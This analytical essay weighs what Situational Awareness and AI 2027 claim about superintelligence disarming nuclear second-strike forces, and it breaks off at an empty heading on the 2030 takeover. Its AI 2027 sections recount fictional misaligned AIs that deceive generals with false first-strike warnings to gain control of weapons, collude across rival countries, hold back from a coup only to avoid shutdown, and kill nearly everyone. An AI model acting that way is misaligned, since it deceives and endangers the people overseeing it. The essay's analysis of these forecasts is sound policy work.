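# What AI 2027 and Situational Awareness claim about neutralizing nuclear second-strike forces

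## Second-strike forces and the two texts

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, are two widely read forecasts about artificial intelligence. Both say that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, could arrive before the end of the 2020s. *Situational Awareness* states outright that a country with superintelligence could probably neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent. *AI 2027* raises the possibility in a story but never shows such an attack taking place. Judging either claim requires knowing what makes a nuclear deterrent hard to neutralize.

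### Why deterrence rests on retaliation

A state deters an attack by convincing its rivals that they would lose more than they could gain by attacking. A nuclear-armed state does this by threatening a nuclear strike in return, which only works if its weapons would survive the attack. A country that kept its whole arsenal on one airfield would deter little, because an enemy could destroy all of it in a morning. In a crisis, the enemy would be tempted to strike early, and the country would be tempted to launch before it lost its arsenal.

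Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate. If two powers can each absorb an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage, a first strike by either is suicidal. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, gave this account on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the same interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, argued that contests between nuclear powers therefore depend less on wealth and weapons than on which side will accept the higher risk of escalation. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, yet there are firm limits to what the United States can force Russia to do. Winter-Levy thinks a country with a large lead in AI would face the same limits as long as its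 rivals' second-strike forces could survive an attack. If those forces became vulnerable, the leading country could threaten and dominate its rivals in a way that no state can today.

Lalwani names three ways to defeat a second-strike force. The first is to destroy the weapons before launch, which requires locating all of them, including submarines at sea and missiles on trucks. Strategists call a complete success a "splendid first strike". The second is to disable nuclear command and control, the people, sensors and communications through which leaders detect an attack and order a launch, so that crews who could fire never receive the order. The third is to build missile defences so good that a rival can no longer credibly threaten to get anything through. The first two are disarming strikes, attacks meant to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used, while missile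 defence stops missiles after launch.

An attacker can combine these methods, which matters for both texts because no single method then has to be perfect. Interceptors that would be hopeless against a full Russian salvo might stop the few missiles left after a disarming strike. But the combination has to be nearly perfect. Russia has roughly 1,800 warheads deployed, so an attack that destroyed 99 percent of them would leave about 18.

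### How the weapons survive

The figures below are estimates for January 2026 from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. They have become harder to check because New START, the last treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

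| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads deployed with forces | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Missiles in silos | 400 Minuteman III | Yars and other types | more than 100 in three new silo fields |
| Road-mobile missiles | none | Yars | DF-41 and other types |
| Ballistic-missile submarines | Ohio class, 280 missile launchers | Borei class and others | Type 094 |

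Ballistic-missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles, survive by staying hidden. As Winter-Levy explained to 80,000 Hours, the searcher faces tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar and almost everything else that works against ships and aircraft. Searchers must therefore rely mainly on sound, but only low frequencies carry far, the sea distorts them, and navies design propellers, hulls and machinery to make as little noise as possible. Nuclear-powered submarines have such trouble hearing one another that they sometimes collide. The United States relies heavily on ballistic-missile submarines. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about half of the American stockpile, some 1,900 warheads, is assigned to their missiles. The US Department of Defense believes that China now keeps a submarine on patrol nearly all the time, though whether it carries nuclear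 warheads is less certain.

Road-mobile missiles ride on large trucks and survive by moving often and hiding under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. Russia and China both rely on them. The United States has none today because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would have been too alarmed to see nuclear missiles driving around their cities. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that China has about 28 launchers for the DF-41, its newest mobile missile in service, based on the garages at the missile's bases. Satellite photographs can show where launchers are based, but not necessarily where each one is on the day of an attack. China also has some 300 launchers for the DF-26, but that missile reaches only 4,000 kilometres, so it threatens American bases in Asia rather than the American mainland.

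An attacker knows where silos are and can aim at them in advance. The missiles inside may still survive because thick concrete protects them, because destroying each silo takes at least one accurate warhead, and because the owner may launch them before the incoming warheads land. This last option, called launch on warning, depends entirely on the command system working for a few minutes under attack. China seems to be acquiring this capability. Kristensen and Korda report that, according to the US Department of Defense, Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of its launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes.

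These differences make "a rival's nuclear deterrent" an imprecise phrase. In both texts the most important rival is China, which has about a seventh as many warheads as Russia and normally stores most of them apart from their missiles. A surprise attack on China would face fewer ready weapons than one on Russia, but it would also have to deal with the storage sites and whatever China had dispersed in a crisis. In *AI 2027* Russia has no notable AI project and plays almost no part in the plot. Its 4,400 warheads would still exist, though, and an argument that China's forces could be neutralized does not necessarily apply to them.

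### Who wrote the two texts, and why

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. By the time he published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). In his announcement, *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, he called the 165-page work an essay series on the "AGI strategic picture" and wrote that each essay should stand on its own.

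Situational Awareness is a first-person argument for a policy programme. It argues that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence first, with a healthy lead over China. To keep that lead, AI companies must guard their secrets far better than they do now, build their largest computing clusters in America, and work with the military and the intelligence agencies. Once it is clear that America will win, it should offer China a deal. Situational Awareness considers an arms-control treaty before that point unlikely to succeed, because either side could gain too much by breaking out of it. One reason it gives for this programme is that a lead in AI could neutralize a nuclear deterrent. If that is true, coming second would be a mortal danger, which would make considerable haste and secrecy seem reasonable. The case for racing is weaker if it is false.

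*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously did governance research at OpenAI. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that it is the promised sequel to Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and Alexander rewrote it in a more engaging style.

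*AI 2027* tells a story, mostly month by month, about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. The story splits into two endings when evidence emerges that OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the "race" ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Its successors gain control of both governments' affairs and eventually kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, as the AI Futures Project recalled in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026).

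*AI 2027* describes its goal as "predictive accuracy" and says that the scenario is not a recommendation. Its authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They think slowing down is the better choice where the two endings split, but they decline to endorse much of what follows. Their recommendation came out in 2026 as a separate scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, America and China agree on a verified deal to avoid a runaway race.

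AI 2027 draws on extrapolated trends in computing power and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises simulating the race, and comments from over 100 readers. The trends support only the early part of the scenario, and AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 substantially more grounded than what follows. The exercises start in April 2027 of the scenario, which the AI Futures Project describes as the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Every passage about nuclear deterrence comes later.

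### Four kinds of claim

Since one text is an essay and the other a story, it helps to sort their claims by how each is made. A claim is *argued* when the author gives reasons for it that a reader can check. In a box beside its story, *AI 2027* points out that the cars a modern plant turns out within twelve months weigh at least as much as the plant itself, and argues that a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences might reproduce itself about as fast, if raw materials held out. A reader can dispute that analogy. A claim is *asserted* when the author states it in his own voice without giving reasons. *Situational Awareness* mentions in a parenthesis that new science might permit "remotely deactivating all the nukes", but does not explain how.

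An event is *depicted* when it happens in the story of AI 2027. For example, by 2029 in the race ending, America and China both have new interceptors and new missiles that are harder to intercept. A claim is *attributed* when a character says or thinks it. In August 2027 of the story, American defence officials ask themselves, "What if AI undermines nuclear deterrence?" AI 2027 plainly treats this as a question that officials would ask, but does not answer it.

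These labels apply to individual passages, and one text can contain several kinds of passage. The car-factory reasoning is argued even though it appears in a work of fiction, and Aschenbrenner's essay contains many assertions.

When Aschenbrenner writes that something "seems likely", he reports his own belief, and a critic can ask him for the grounds. AI 2027 is a story, so a sentence in it does not show what its authors believe in the same way, and sometimes the speaker is lying or may be. In the 2028 section of the race ending, Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 designed to serve its own ends, convinces the American military that China is building weapons for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. Agent-5 wants to run the military's weapons, and the Chinese systems are making the same case about the Americans in Beijing. Quoting Agent-5's claim as AI 2027's assessment of Chinese capabilities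 would mean relying on a character with a motive to lie.

The events depicted in *AI 2027* need a different sort of care. The scenario had to follow one future out of many, and its authors write that they are not particularly attached to the one they chose. Their choice still has some value as evidence. Kokotajlo and his colleagues took the forecasting seriously enough to offer cash to anyone who changed their minds about a forecast, and they found each event at least plausible enough to include in their best guess. We can't tell from the story alone how plausible they found it, and some of the more striking phrases may reflect Alexander's writing style more than anyone's forecast.

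*AI 2027* may also depict less capable AI than its authors think possible. In a note on persuasion, they say they deliberately avoided claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. They left such feats out of the plot, but think the story probably underestimates how persuasive such a system would be. They may have shown similar restraint about weapons. In the race ending, the two countries' AI systems bargain to avoid fighting each other, so the plot never needs a disarming strike, and its absence is no evidence that the authors think one would fail.

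## The argument in Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner makes his nuclear claim in a chapter of Situational Awareness called "The Free World Must Prevail". One of its subheadings reads "The military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". The passage under it is only a few paragraphs long, because Aschenbrenner is relying on a longer argument that he began in an earlier chapter. He does not number his premises, but there are four of them, and he supports them very unevenly:

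1. AI systems take over AI research, soon become superintelligent, and then do the research in other fields too. (Argued, at length for AI research and more briefly for the rest.)
2. Decades of military technology therefore arrive within years. (Argued, but thinly.)
3. A technological lead of that size decides wars. (Argued, from a historical analogy.)
4. The advantage extends to nuclear forces, so the leading country could disarm its rival before the rival fires. (Asserted.)

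### From automated research to new weapons

Aschenbrenner devotes most of his effort to premise 1. In the second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates how many automated researchers the computers of 2027 could run. He assumes tens of millions of chips at about a dollar an hour each. He estimates how many tokens (words or parts of words) a dollar of computing produces from the price of GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, which was about three cents per thousand tokens. At that rate, the chips would generate roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, this equals the output of about 200 million people. He sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million.

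Situational Awareness claims that 100 million automated researchers would speed up progress tenfold, enough to fit a decade of improvements in AI algorithms into a year. The speed-up would come from writing fewer bugs, testing more ideas at small scale and choosing experiments better. Progress would not be a million times faster than with the few hundred researchers at a leading lab, because experiments also use computing power and most of the new researchers would be waiting for it.

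Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that ideas get harder to find. By his estimate, algorithms improve about a hundredfold in four years, while the research effort at a leading lab has grown perhaps tenfold over a similar period. If that is right, each round of progress supplies more automated research than the next round needs, so the process can sustain itself. The best counterargument, in his view, comes from his friend James Bradbury, who argues that tens of thousands of academics add little to progress at the frontier, apparently because they lack computing power.

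Premise 2 is harder to support, partly because of Aschenbrenner's own case for premise 1. He says AI research is easy to automate because people can do all of it on a computer, while automating biology might require a lot of laboratory work. Weapons research is more like biology. Someone designing a network to detect submarines can simulate the ocean, but eventually has to build the sensors and test them on submarines whose crews are trying to hide.

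Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to solve robotics too. He thinks it is mainly a software problem and would cause a delay of a few years at most. Robots would then run physical experiments at ten times human speed or more, and simulation would replace many other experiments. Situational Awareness therefore forecasts a century of research and development in a matter of years. Aschenbrenner grants that regulation and social resistance would slow the wider economy, but expects military competition to overcome such barriers.

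This argument lacks the estimates he gave for AI research. Fitting a century of military advances into less than a decade, as the later chapter describes, requires a speed-up of more than ten times. That is at least as large as the speed-up he defends for AI research, and experiments in military fields are slower. His reasons for the tenfold figure, such as fewer software bugs and cheap small-scale tests, don't obviously carry over to submarine hunting or missile interception. Premise 2 may still be true for some weapons. Drones and software have short design cycles, and an AI that could only write better targeting software would be militarily useful within months.

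### The Gulf War analogy

To show what a lead of decades is worth in battle, Aschenbrenner turns to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had ample time to dig in, which would normally oblige an attacker to bring three or even five times as many soldiers. But the coalition had a technological lead that he puts at 20 to 30 years: guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. Situational Awareness gives these losses:

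| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 292 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| Tanks lost | 31 | more than 3,000 |

Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because each year would bring many years' worth of new weapons.

The Gulf War is reasonable evidence about conventional war, but it is one case, and Situational Awareness does not explain how it measured the technological lead. The two armies also differed in more than technology, and the figure of 100 hours leaves out the more than five weeks of bombing before the ground attack. Still, the case supports premise 3 as long as the loser has only conventional forces.

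The Gulf War gives no support to premise 4, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The ratio of losses largely decides a conventional war. The coalition lost about one tank for every hundred that Iraq lost, and nobody in Washington thought the loss of 31 tanks was unacceptable. A nuclear attacker has to worry about how many weapons the victim has left. Even if only one warhead survives for every hundred destroyed, that one could hit a city. So the loss ratio, the war's most impressive figure, matters much less when the loser can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

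Aschenbrenner's other historical examples have the same gap. In the second chapter he recalls that Cortés and about 500 Spaniards conquered an Aztec empire of several million, and that Pizarro took the Inca empire with some 300. Neither empire could retaliate against Spain. He also asks readers to imagine the military history of the twentieth century compressed into less than a decade, from horses and rifles to tanks, then to nuclear missiles, then to stealth and precision weapons that can defeat an enemy who never sees them coming. But the United States has already developed stealth and precision weapons, at ordinary speed, and it still cannot fight Russia the way the coalition fought Iraq.

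The early atomic age is a closer parallel, and Aschenbrenner draws it himself, writing that superintelligence will create a situation unseen since then, in which those who have it hold "complete dominance over those who don't". Experts and officials often make the comparison, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. But it gives his argument little support, because the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs. He could fairly reply that America had few bombs at the time, and that superintelligence would supply many kinds of weapon at once. But then history offers no example of what premise 4 describes, a country using a technological lead to disarm a nuclear power.

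### From "likely" to "no contest"

In its paragraph on nuclear weapons, Situational Awareness lists four ways to neutralize them: sensor networks that locate the quietest current submarines and mobile launchers, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces and "decapitate" them, missile defences with thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile, and new science that might switch the weapons off from afar. It gives an example only for missile defence, Israel's interception of an Iranian attack. For the other three, it gives no detection range, no account of how a drone would disable a missile, and no estimate of how many weapons would survive. Naming the mechanisms gives critics more to examine than a bare prediction would, but it is not a reason to think they would work.

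His confidence rises as the passage goes on. He first writes that it "seems likely" the advantage would be enough to take out an adversary's deterrent preemptively, and he describes each means of doing so as something that "could" happen. Then he writes, "It would simply be no contest." He means that the leader could obliterate a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties", not that both sides could destroy each other. He says a lead of a couple of years "would mean complete dominance". He gives no reason along the way for the added certainty. When he turns to a lead of mere months, he goes back to "plausible" and "perhaps".

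The phrase about casualties in Situational Awareness sets a very demanding standard. To leave fewer than one of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed warheads on average, an attacker would have to stop more than 99.94 percent of them. For China's whole stockpile, the figure is about 99.84 percent. Combining methods would make this standard easier to meet. If a disarming strike destroyed 95 percent of the Russian warheads and interceptors stopped 99 percent of the remaining 90, about one would get through. But a submarine that escapes detection keeps all its missiles, and drones that slip across a border would not stop a submarine already at sea.

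Just before the nuclear passage, Aschenbrenner admits that "we don't know the limits of science" or the many frictions that could slow things down. He answers that a decisive military advantage does not need any "godlike" advances. The Gulf example supports him for conventional war, where better tank sights and guided bombs were enough. His answer is much weaker for premise 4, which requires near-perfect success, because nobody knows whether ordinary advances would provide it. The limits of science matter here. If seawater doesn't carry enough information about a quiet submarine, a billion more researchers will not find it by listening. Frictions matter too, because a disarming strike needs equipment that has been built, tested and put in position, not just designed in a data centre.

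*Situational Awareness* also contains broader hedges. In the second chapter, Aschenbrenner calls the error bars on the power of superintelligence "extremely large". In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he writes that he has "almost certainly" got important parts of the story wrong and that he is presenting the scenario he believes is the single most likely. These warnings don't distinguish his forecast for computer chips from his claim about submarines, which has far less support. "It seems likely" remains the most accurate statement of his nuclear claim.

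### Other passages on deterrence

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take charge of developing superintelligence. He also returns to deterrence, this time with America as the target, and lists "stealthy drone swarms that could execute a preemptive strike on our nuclear deterrent" among the threats the country would have to survive. He writes that the whole American arsenal will "probably" be obsolete by the early 2030s, and he wants the first superintelligences to work on countermeasures.

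If those countermeasures are possible, they also limit what America could do to other countries, because a rival with its own advanced AI, even a somewhat weaker one, could look for ways to protect its missiles from drones. The claim in "The Free World Must Prevail" concerns current submarines and militaries without superintelligence, so it describes a rival that does not advance while the leader does. But in the same chapter, Aschenbrenner argues that China can be competitive and may steal the leading American systems.

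That chapter also presents deterrence as less settled. Aschenbrenner writes that new defences could "rapidly and repeatedly upend deterrence equilibria", and he worries about a close race in which both countries keep inventing weapons that destabilize deterrence. He imagines nuclear arsenals growing by orders of magnitude and "new delivery mechanisms that are undetectable". Such weapons would help a country preserve its ability to retaliate. If superintelligence can produce better ways to hide missiles as well as better ways to find them, a lead is an advantage only while detection stays ahead of concealment.

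Situational Awareness explains in an endnote that arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain a decisive edge by secretly building more. It argues that rapid technological change removes this stability. Another endnote concerns the "tremendous" incentives it predicts for first strikes on a rival's superintelligence computing clusters, before the rival can turn its lead into impenetrable missile defences or drone swarms. The country deciding whether to attack would still have its nuclear weapons.

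Aschenbrenner gives less detail in the remaining passages. In the second chapter, he suggests that superhuman hacking might "deactivate" an adversary's military and that lasers might make missile defence invulnerable, but he does not discuss nuclear forces specifically. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter on protecting AI secrets, he writes that superintelligence will be "utterly decisive" in military competition. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, about controlling systems smarter than people, he warns that a country that kept AI out of its military would face "complete dominance by adversaries", but he does not mention nuclear deterrence. These passages repeat his conclusion with varying force. He comes closest to defending it in the nuclear paragraph, where he names mechanisms.

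### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, answered Aschenbrenner by name in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Lawfare, 2025). They accept that the first country with AGI might win a conventional war against anyone, perhaps against everyone at once. They argue that the most important question is whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence. In their view, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if deterrence holds. If AGI breaks it, everyone is in grave danger whoever wins, because countries will take extreme risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

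Goldstein and Salib are unsure which of these is true, and say that Aschenbrenner could be right. They are doubtful mainly because nuclear weapons are primitive. The first bombs contained no computers. Conventional explosives drove a small quantity of fissile material together until it went critical. Missiles use microprocessors for guidance, but can run on technology that engineers of the 1950s would recognize. Goldstein and Salib add that the American arsenal is split between land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, that its weapons are not networked and so "cannot be directly hacked", and that physics limits how much usable sound travels through churning seawater. They concede that an attacker might hack the systems that transmit launch orders. They think the most common mistake about AI is to underrate it, and the next most common is to imagine a machine so powerful that no task is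 too hard for it.

Goldstein and Salib also point out that a threatened country would respond. As far as the public knows, only the American president can order a launch, so assassinating the president by drone could dangerously delay one. The United States could give more people that authority. A country could build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless it regularly receives a coded signal to hold off. A weaker state could hide a nuclear stockpile in a remote place and threaten to set it off there, relying on nuclear winter to ruin its attacker's climate. Missile defence would be useless, since there would be no missile to intercept. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because they raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch, but think a government that feared domination might adopt them.

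Finally, *Situational Awareness* considers what an AI lead would achieve if deterrence held. It argues that nuclear weapons deter only attacks that the defender would risk nuclear war to stop. The American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and the United States could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country with AGI could therefore win proxy wars and would probably start more of them. If the United States fell behind in the AI race, it would lose "the power to police the globe" but could still defend its own territory.

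*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also concludes that a country with superintelligence would have difficulty disarming a nuclear rival, which makes a decisive advantage less likely. It argues that a country can keep its command systems physically cut off from outside networks, and that an attack by miniature drones would probably miss some weapons, leaving "potentially dozens" of warheads to retaliate with. Like Goldstein and Salib, IAPS offers a judgement about what is likely, without a calculation.

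### What Aschenbrenner could answer

Aschenbrenner has a good reply to part of this. Goldstein and Salib follow OpenAI's charter in defining AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Aschenbrenner's claim is about superintelligence after decades of further weapons research, so some of their doubts concern a weaker attacker than the one he describes. Simplicity also protects a weapon from only some attacks. A bomb without a computer can't be hacked, but a drone can still damage the missile carrying it, and a submarine without a network connection is still vulnerable if an attacker can hear it. Goldstein and Salib also mostly describe the American arsenal, but the rival Aschenbrenner most wants to beat is China, which has much smaller nuclear forces.

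Aschenbrenner could also argue that hardening takes time and warning. New submarines take many years to build, and a government that had not grasped what its rival's AI could do might not start. This argument is less convincing for simpler measures, since a president could delegate launch authority with an order. Aschenbrenner also expects China to notice the stakes and make an all-out effort to catch up, and a country that alarmed would presumably try to protect its missiles too.

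Their claim that a broken deterrent is dangerous whoever wins challenges Aschenbrenner's politics more directly, since he offers winning as the remedy. His answer is a deal that the United States would offer its rivals once it is sure to win. Situational Awareness proposes that the United States promise not to interfere in their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on dangerous technology. He hopes this would head off a desperate last attack. It would only work if Chinese leaders believed the promise, and they would have to decide while they could still retaliate but, if he is right, would soon lose that ability.

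Situational Awareness would be easiest to defend if it dropped "no contest" and the promise of few casualties. It could instead claim that superintelligence might make a rival doubt whether enough of its own weapons would survive, and that this doubt would have some value in a crisis. But the attacker would also have doubts, and it would risk losing its cities if the attack failed.

Aschenbrenner could weaken his argument further and claim only that a lead in AI is worth having for its advantage in proxy wars, which Goldstein and Salib concede. That would still justify guarding AI secrets and building computing clusters in America, but not his claim that "the free world's very survival" is at stake. On Goldstein and Salib's account, a country that came second in AI could lose its influence over the South China Sea and still be safe from invasion at home.

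## What AI 2027 says and shows

*AI 2027* makes no nuclear claim like Aschenbrenner's in either of its endings. About ten short passages mention nuclear weapons or a war between America and China, and in many of them a character is asking, fearing or promising something. Nobody fires a nuclear weapon or attempts a disarming strike in either ending.

| Date in the story | Ending | Passage | Kind of claim |
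|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Before the split | Officials ask whether AI undermines deterrence, and diplomats ask whether nuclear war could then be avoided | Attributed |
| November 2027 | Race | China's leader understands that AI could let America change his regime | Attributed, though the narrator seems to agree |
| December 2027 | Race | Agent-5 avoids risks partly because humans have nuclear weapons | Asserted, in a footnote |
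| December 2027 | Slowdown | China considers going to war over America's growing lead | Depicted |
| February 2028 | Slowdown | An AI adviser warns of nuclear war, and the President takes the risk | Attributed |
| 2028 | Race | Agent-5 warns of an "AI-assisted nuclear first strike" by China | Attributed |
| 2028 | Race | Undersea drones could tail and attack submarines | Asserted as an idea, in a footnote |
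| 2029 | Race | Both countries have new interceptors and new missiles | Depicted |
| 2030 | Race | Drones kill the last survivors, including sailors on submarines | Depicted |
| 2030 | Slowdown | A coup planned by AIs topples the Chinese government | Depicted |

### Questions without answers

In AI 2027, AI systems are doing most of the AI research by August 2027, and the White House has noticed. Defence officials start to take seriously what they had treated as hypothetical a year earlier. They ask whether AI undermines nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead would let one side's hackers leave the other "blind and defenseless". The US lead over China in the story is much shorter, at two months in August and three months in November.

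In AI 2027, diplomats consider whether America and China could avoid nuclear war if AI progress threatened to overturn nuclear deterrence. They think past nuclear treaties might be a starting point for an agreement on AI, since large data centres are hard to miss. But Washington would rather extend its lead, and China asks for talks without success.

The officials' questions don't show that the worry is justified, because officials can fear things that are impossible. The actions that follow are a little more informative. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan conventional attacks on Chinese data centres, but only as a last resort. In October, when OpenBrain's staff argue over whether to stop using Agent-4, they still consider such strikes "extreme and unlikely". Fear of Chinese retaliation would be an obvious reason for this caution, though nobody in the story mentions it.

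The President also wonders whether it is safe to connect AI systems to military command networks. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say this has not yet happened with the latest models, although the military has tried older ones for surveillance and data analysis. They do not single out nuclear command.

### Nuclear weapons as a threat to the AI

In the race ending, China's General Secretary offers large concessions in November 2027 in exchange for a pause. One of his reasons is that he "understands" that sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States easily cause regime change in China. The narrator seems to agree, since "understands" implies that the belief is true. This is the closest the race ending comes to Aschenbrenner's conclusion, because China is a nuclear power and its leader evidently doubts that his missiles would save him. But propaganda, blackmail or disloyal officials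 might bring about regime change without any missiles being destroyed, and AI 2027 doesn't say which method he fears.

A month later, Agent-5 could plausibly stage an open coup against the American government, but it decides against this because people could probably still shut it down. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that humans still have the advantage in physical capabilities and in "things like access to nuclear weapons". A rash move might let humans stop Agent-5 for good, or delay it for a long time. Starting to colonize space a few years later would lose it only a tiny part of what it could eventually reach.

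So nuclear weapons do deter the superintelligence in *AI 2027*. This counts against the idea that superintelligence makes nuclear arsenals irrelevant as soon as it exists. It counts less against Aschenbrenner's argument, because he imagines a country that has had time to use its superintelligence to develop weapons. In December 2027, by contrast, Agent-5 has no army or factories of its own, and the people it fears control the buildings it runs in.

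### The first-strike warning

In 2028, Agent-5 warns the generals about a nuclear first strike and tells them that China is also using DeepCent's models to build drones, robots, advanced hypersonic missiles and interceptors. It promises weapons that could resist whatever China can produce within a few months. The generals dislike taking humans "out of the loop", but they speed up Agent-5's deployment.

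AI 2027 never confirms that China is planning a first strike. Just before this passage, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, its misaligned Chinese counterpart, agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Washington and Beijing then receive matching warnings, and each warning makes the other more credible. Because each government believed its own AI, American intelligence would see China arming and Chinese intelligence would see America arming. Much of what Agent-5 says about new Chinese weapons could become true simply because both governments acted on the warnings.

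A warning of this kind could work even if a disarming strike were impossible, as long as the generals couldn't rule one out. A country that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a strong reason to speed up its decisions, and letting a machine make some of those decisions is one way to do that. The passage is therefore a fairly plausible account of how fear of losing second-strike forces might give an AI power, but it isn't evidence about what the AI's weapons could do to those forces.

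AI 2027 doesn't specify whether the generals let Agent-5 into nuclear command. It mentions only "the military and military-industrial complex". If they did, Agent-5 could later block a launch order, which would be enough to explain why the United States launches no nuclear weapons in 2030.

### The weapons Agent-5 promises

Kokotajlo and Lifland attach a footnote to Agent-5's promise, with what they call a "still very incomplete" list of ideas:

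- Undersea drones would find and tail enemy nuclear submarines on their own, ready to attack "in unison to neutralize a second-strike". Perhaps a few thousand would be needed.
- Small kamikaze drones would fly without a signal from a pilot. A few spies could smuggle in large numbers of them and launch swarms at data centres and military bases from a few kilometres away.
- Agent-5 would take over military intelligence and go through the data that close to a million people process today, faster, more cheaply and with better conclusions.
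- It would help with command and control, having shown in every war game and simulation that it is by far the best strategist America has.
- It would carry out espionage and counterespionage, including hacking, surveillance, interrogation and the recruitment of sources.

The race ending explicitly mentions a second strike only for the undersea drones, which makes them its closest parallel to Aschenbrenner's sensor networks for locating submarines. Kokotajlo and Lifland present the drones only as an example of what a superintelligence might offer to build. They don't say, as Aschenbrenner does, that an attack on second-strike forces would probably succeed.

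The footnote is hard to label because the promise comes from Agent-5, which has a motive to exaggerate, while the list is in the authors' own words. They presumably thought the undersea drones plausible enough to include, but AI 2027 gives no reasons for thinking so. It doesn't explain how a drone would detect a quiet submarine, how it would keep up with one for weeks, or why a few thousand drones would be enough. In the story, new factories are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028, so finding and following the submarines would be harder than building the drones.

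Attacking the submarines "in unison" matters because if the drones sank one an hour before the others, the remaining crews might receive an order to fire. A simultaneous attack would prevent this only if a drone were following every submarine on patrol at that moment. It would also leave the missiles on land. The kamikaze drones might hit some of those at their bases, though the list does not mention missile bases, and strikes there would miss any missile truck that had already left its garage.

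The submarine-hunting drones also fit badly with the protection Agent-5 promises the generals, because they would protect America only by removing one source of Chinese missiles. A Chinese admiral who discovered the drones following his fleet would reasonably conclude that America was preparing a disarming strike. The discovery would also be some evidence for the warning his own country's AI had been giving.

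### An arms race that ends in a deal

Besides the new interceptors and intercontinental missiles of 2029, both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them, and flocks of bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones. AI 2027 does not mention the undersea drones again, so it is unclear whether anyone built them.

AI 2027 mentions the new missiles and the new interceptors in the same sentence and doesn't indicate which is ahead. Neither country would have much reason to keep improving its missiles if interceptors could stop all of them, or if the other side could destroy them before launch. The passage therefore suggests that both countries still think their missiles might get through. This is closer to the adaptation that Goldstein and Salib expect than to Aschenbrenner's "no contest". But China has its own superintelligence in this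 story, unlike the rival in Aschenbrenner's nuclear passage.

The countries then agree to end the build-up and replace both of their AI systems with a single successor, Consensus-1. It is a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned systems, which "didn't want to have to fight each other", though the countries believe it will want both nations to flourish. The narrator doesn't say why the systems wanted to avoid a fight. Nuclear damage to their data centres would be a good reason, but so would heavy losses in any war between near equals.

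In a box beside the story, AI 2027 argues that such a deal could hold without trust. If one country broke the agreement when the replacement was 30 percent complete, it would have to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI, as well as everything its adversary had. Either side could hide a few data centres, but once most of its machines ran AI loyal to the treaty, they would hunt down the hidden ones. The argument doesn't carry over neatly to warheads, because a hidden data centre is useful to a cheater only while it keeps running, whereas a few hidden warheads could deter an enemy just by existing. The countries in the story stop building weapons, but the story never mentions anyone dismantling the nuclear missiles, so presumably they are still there in 2030.

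### The takeover of 2030

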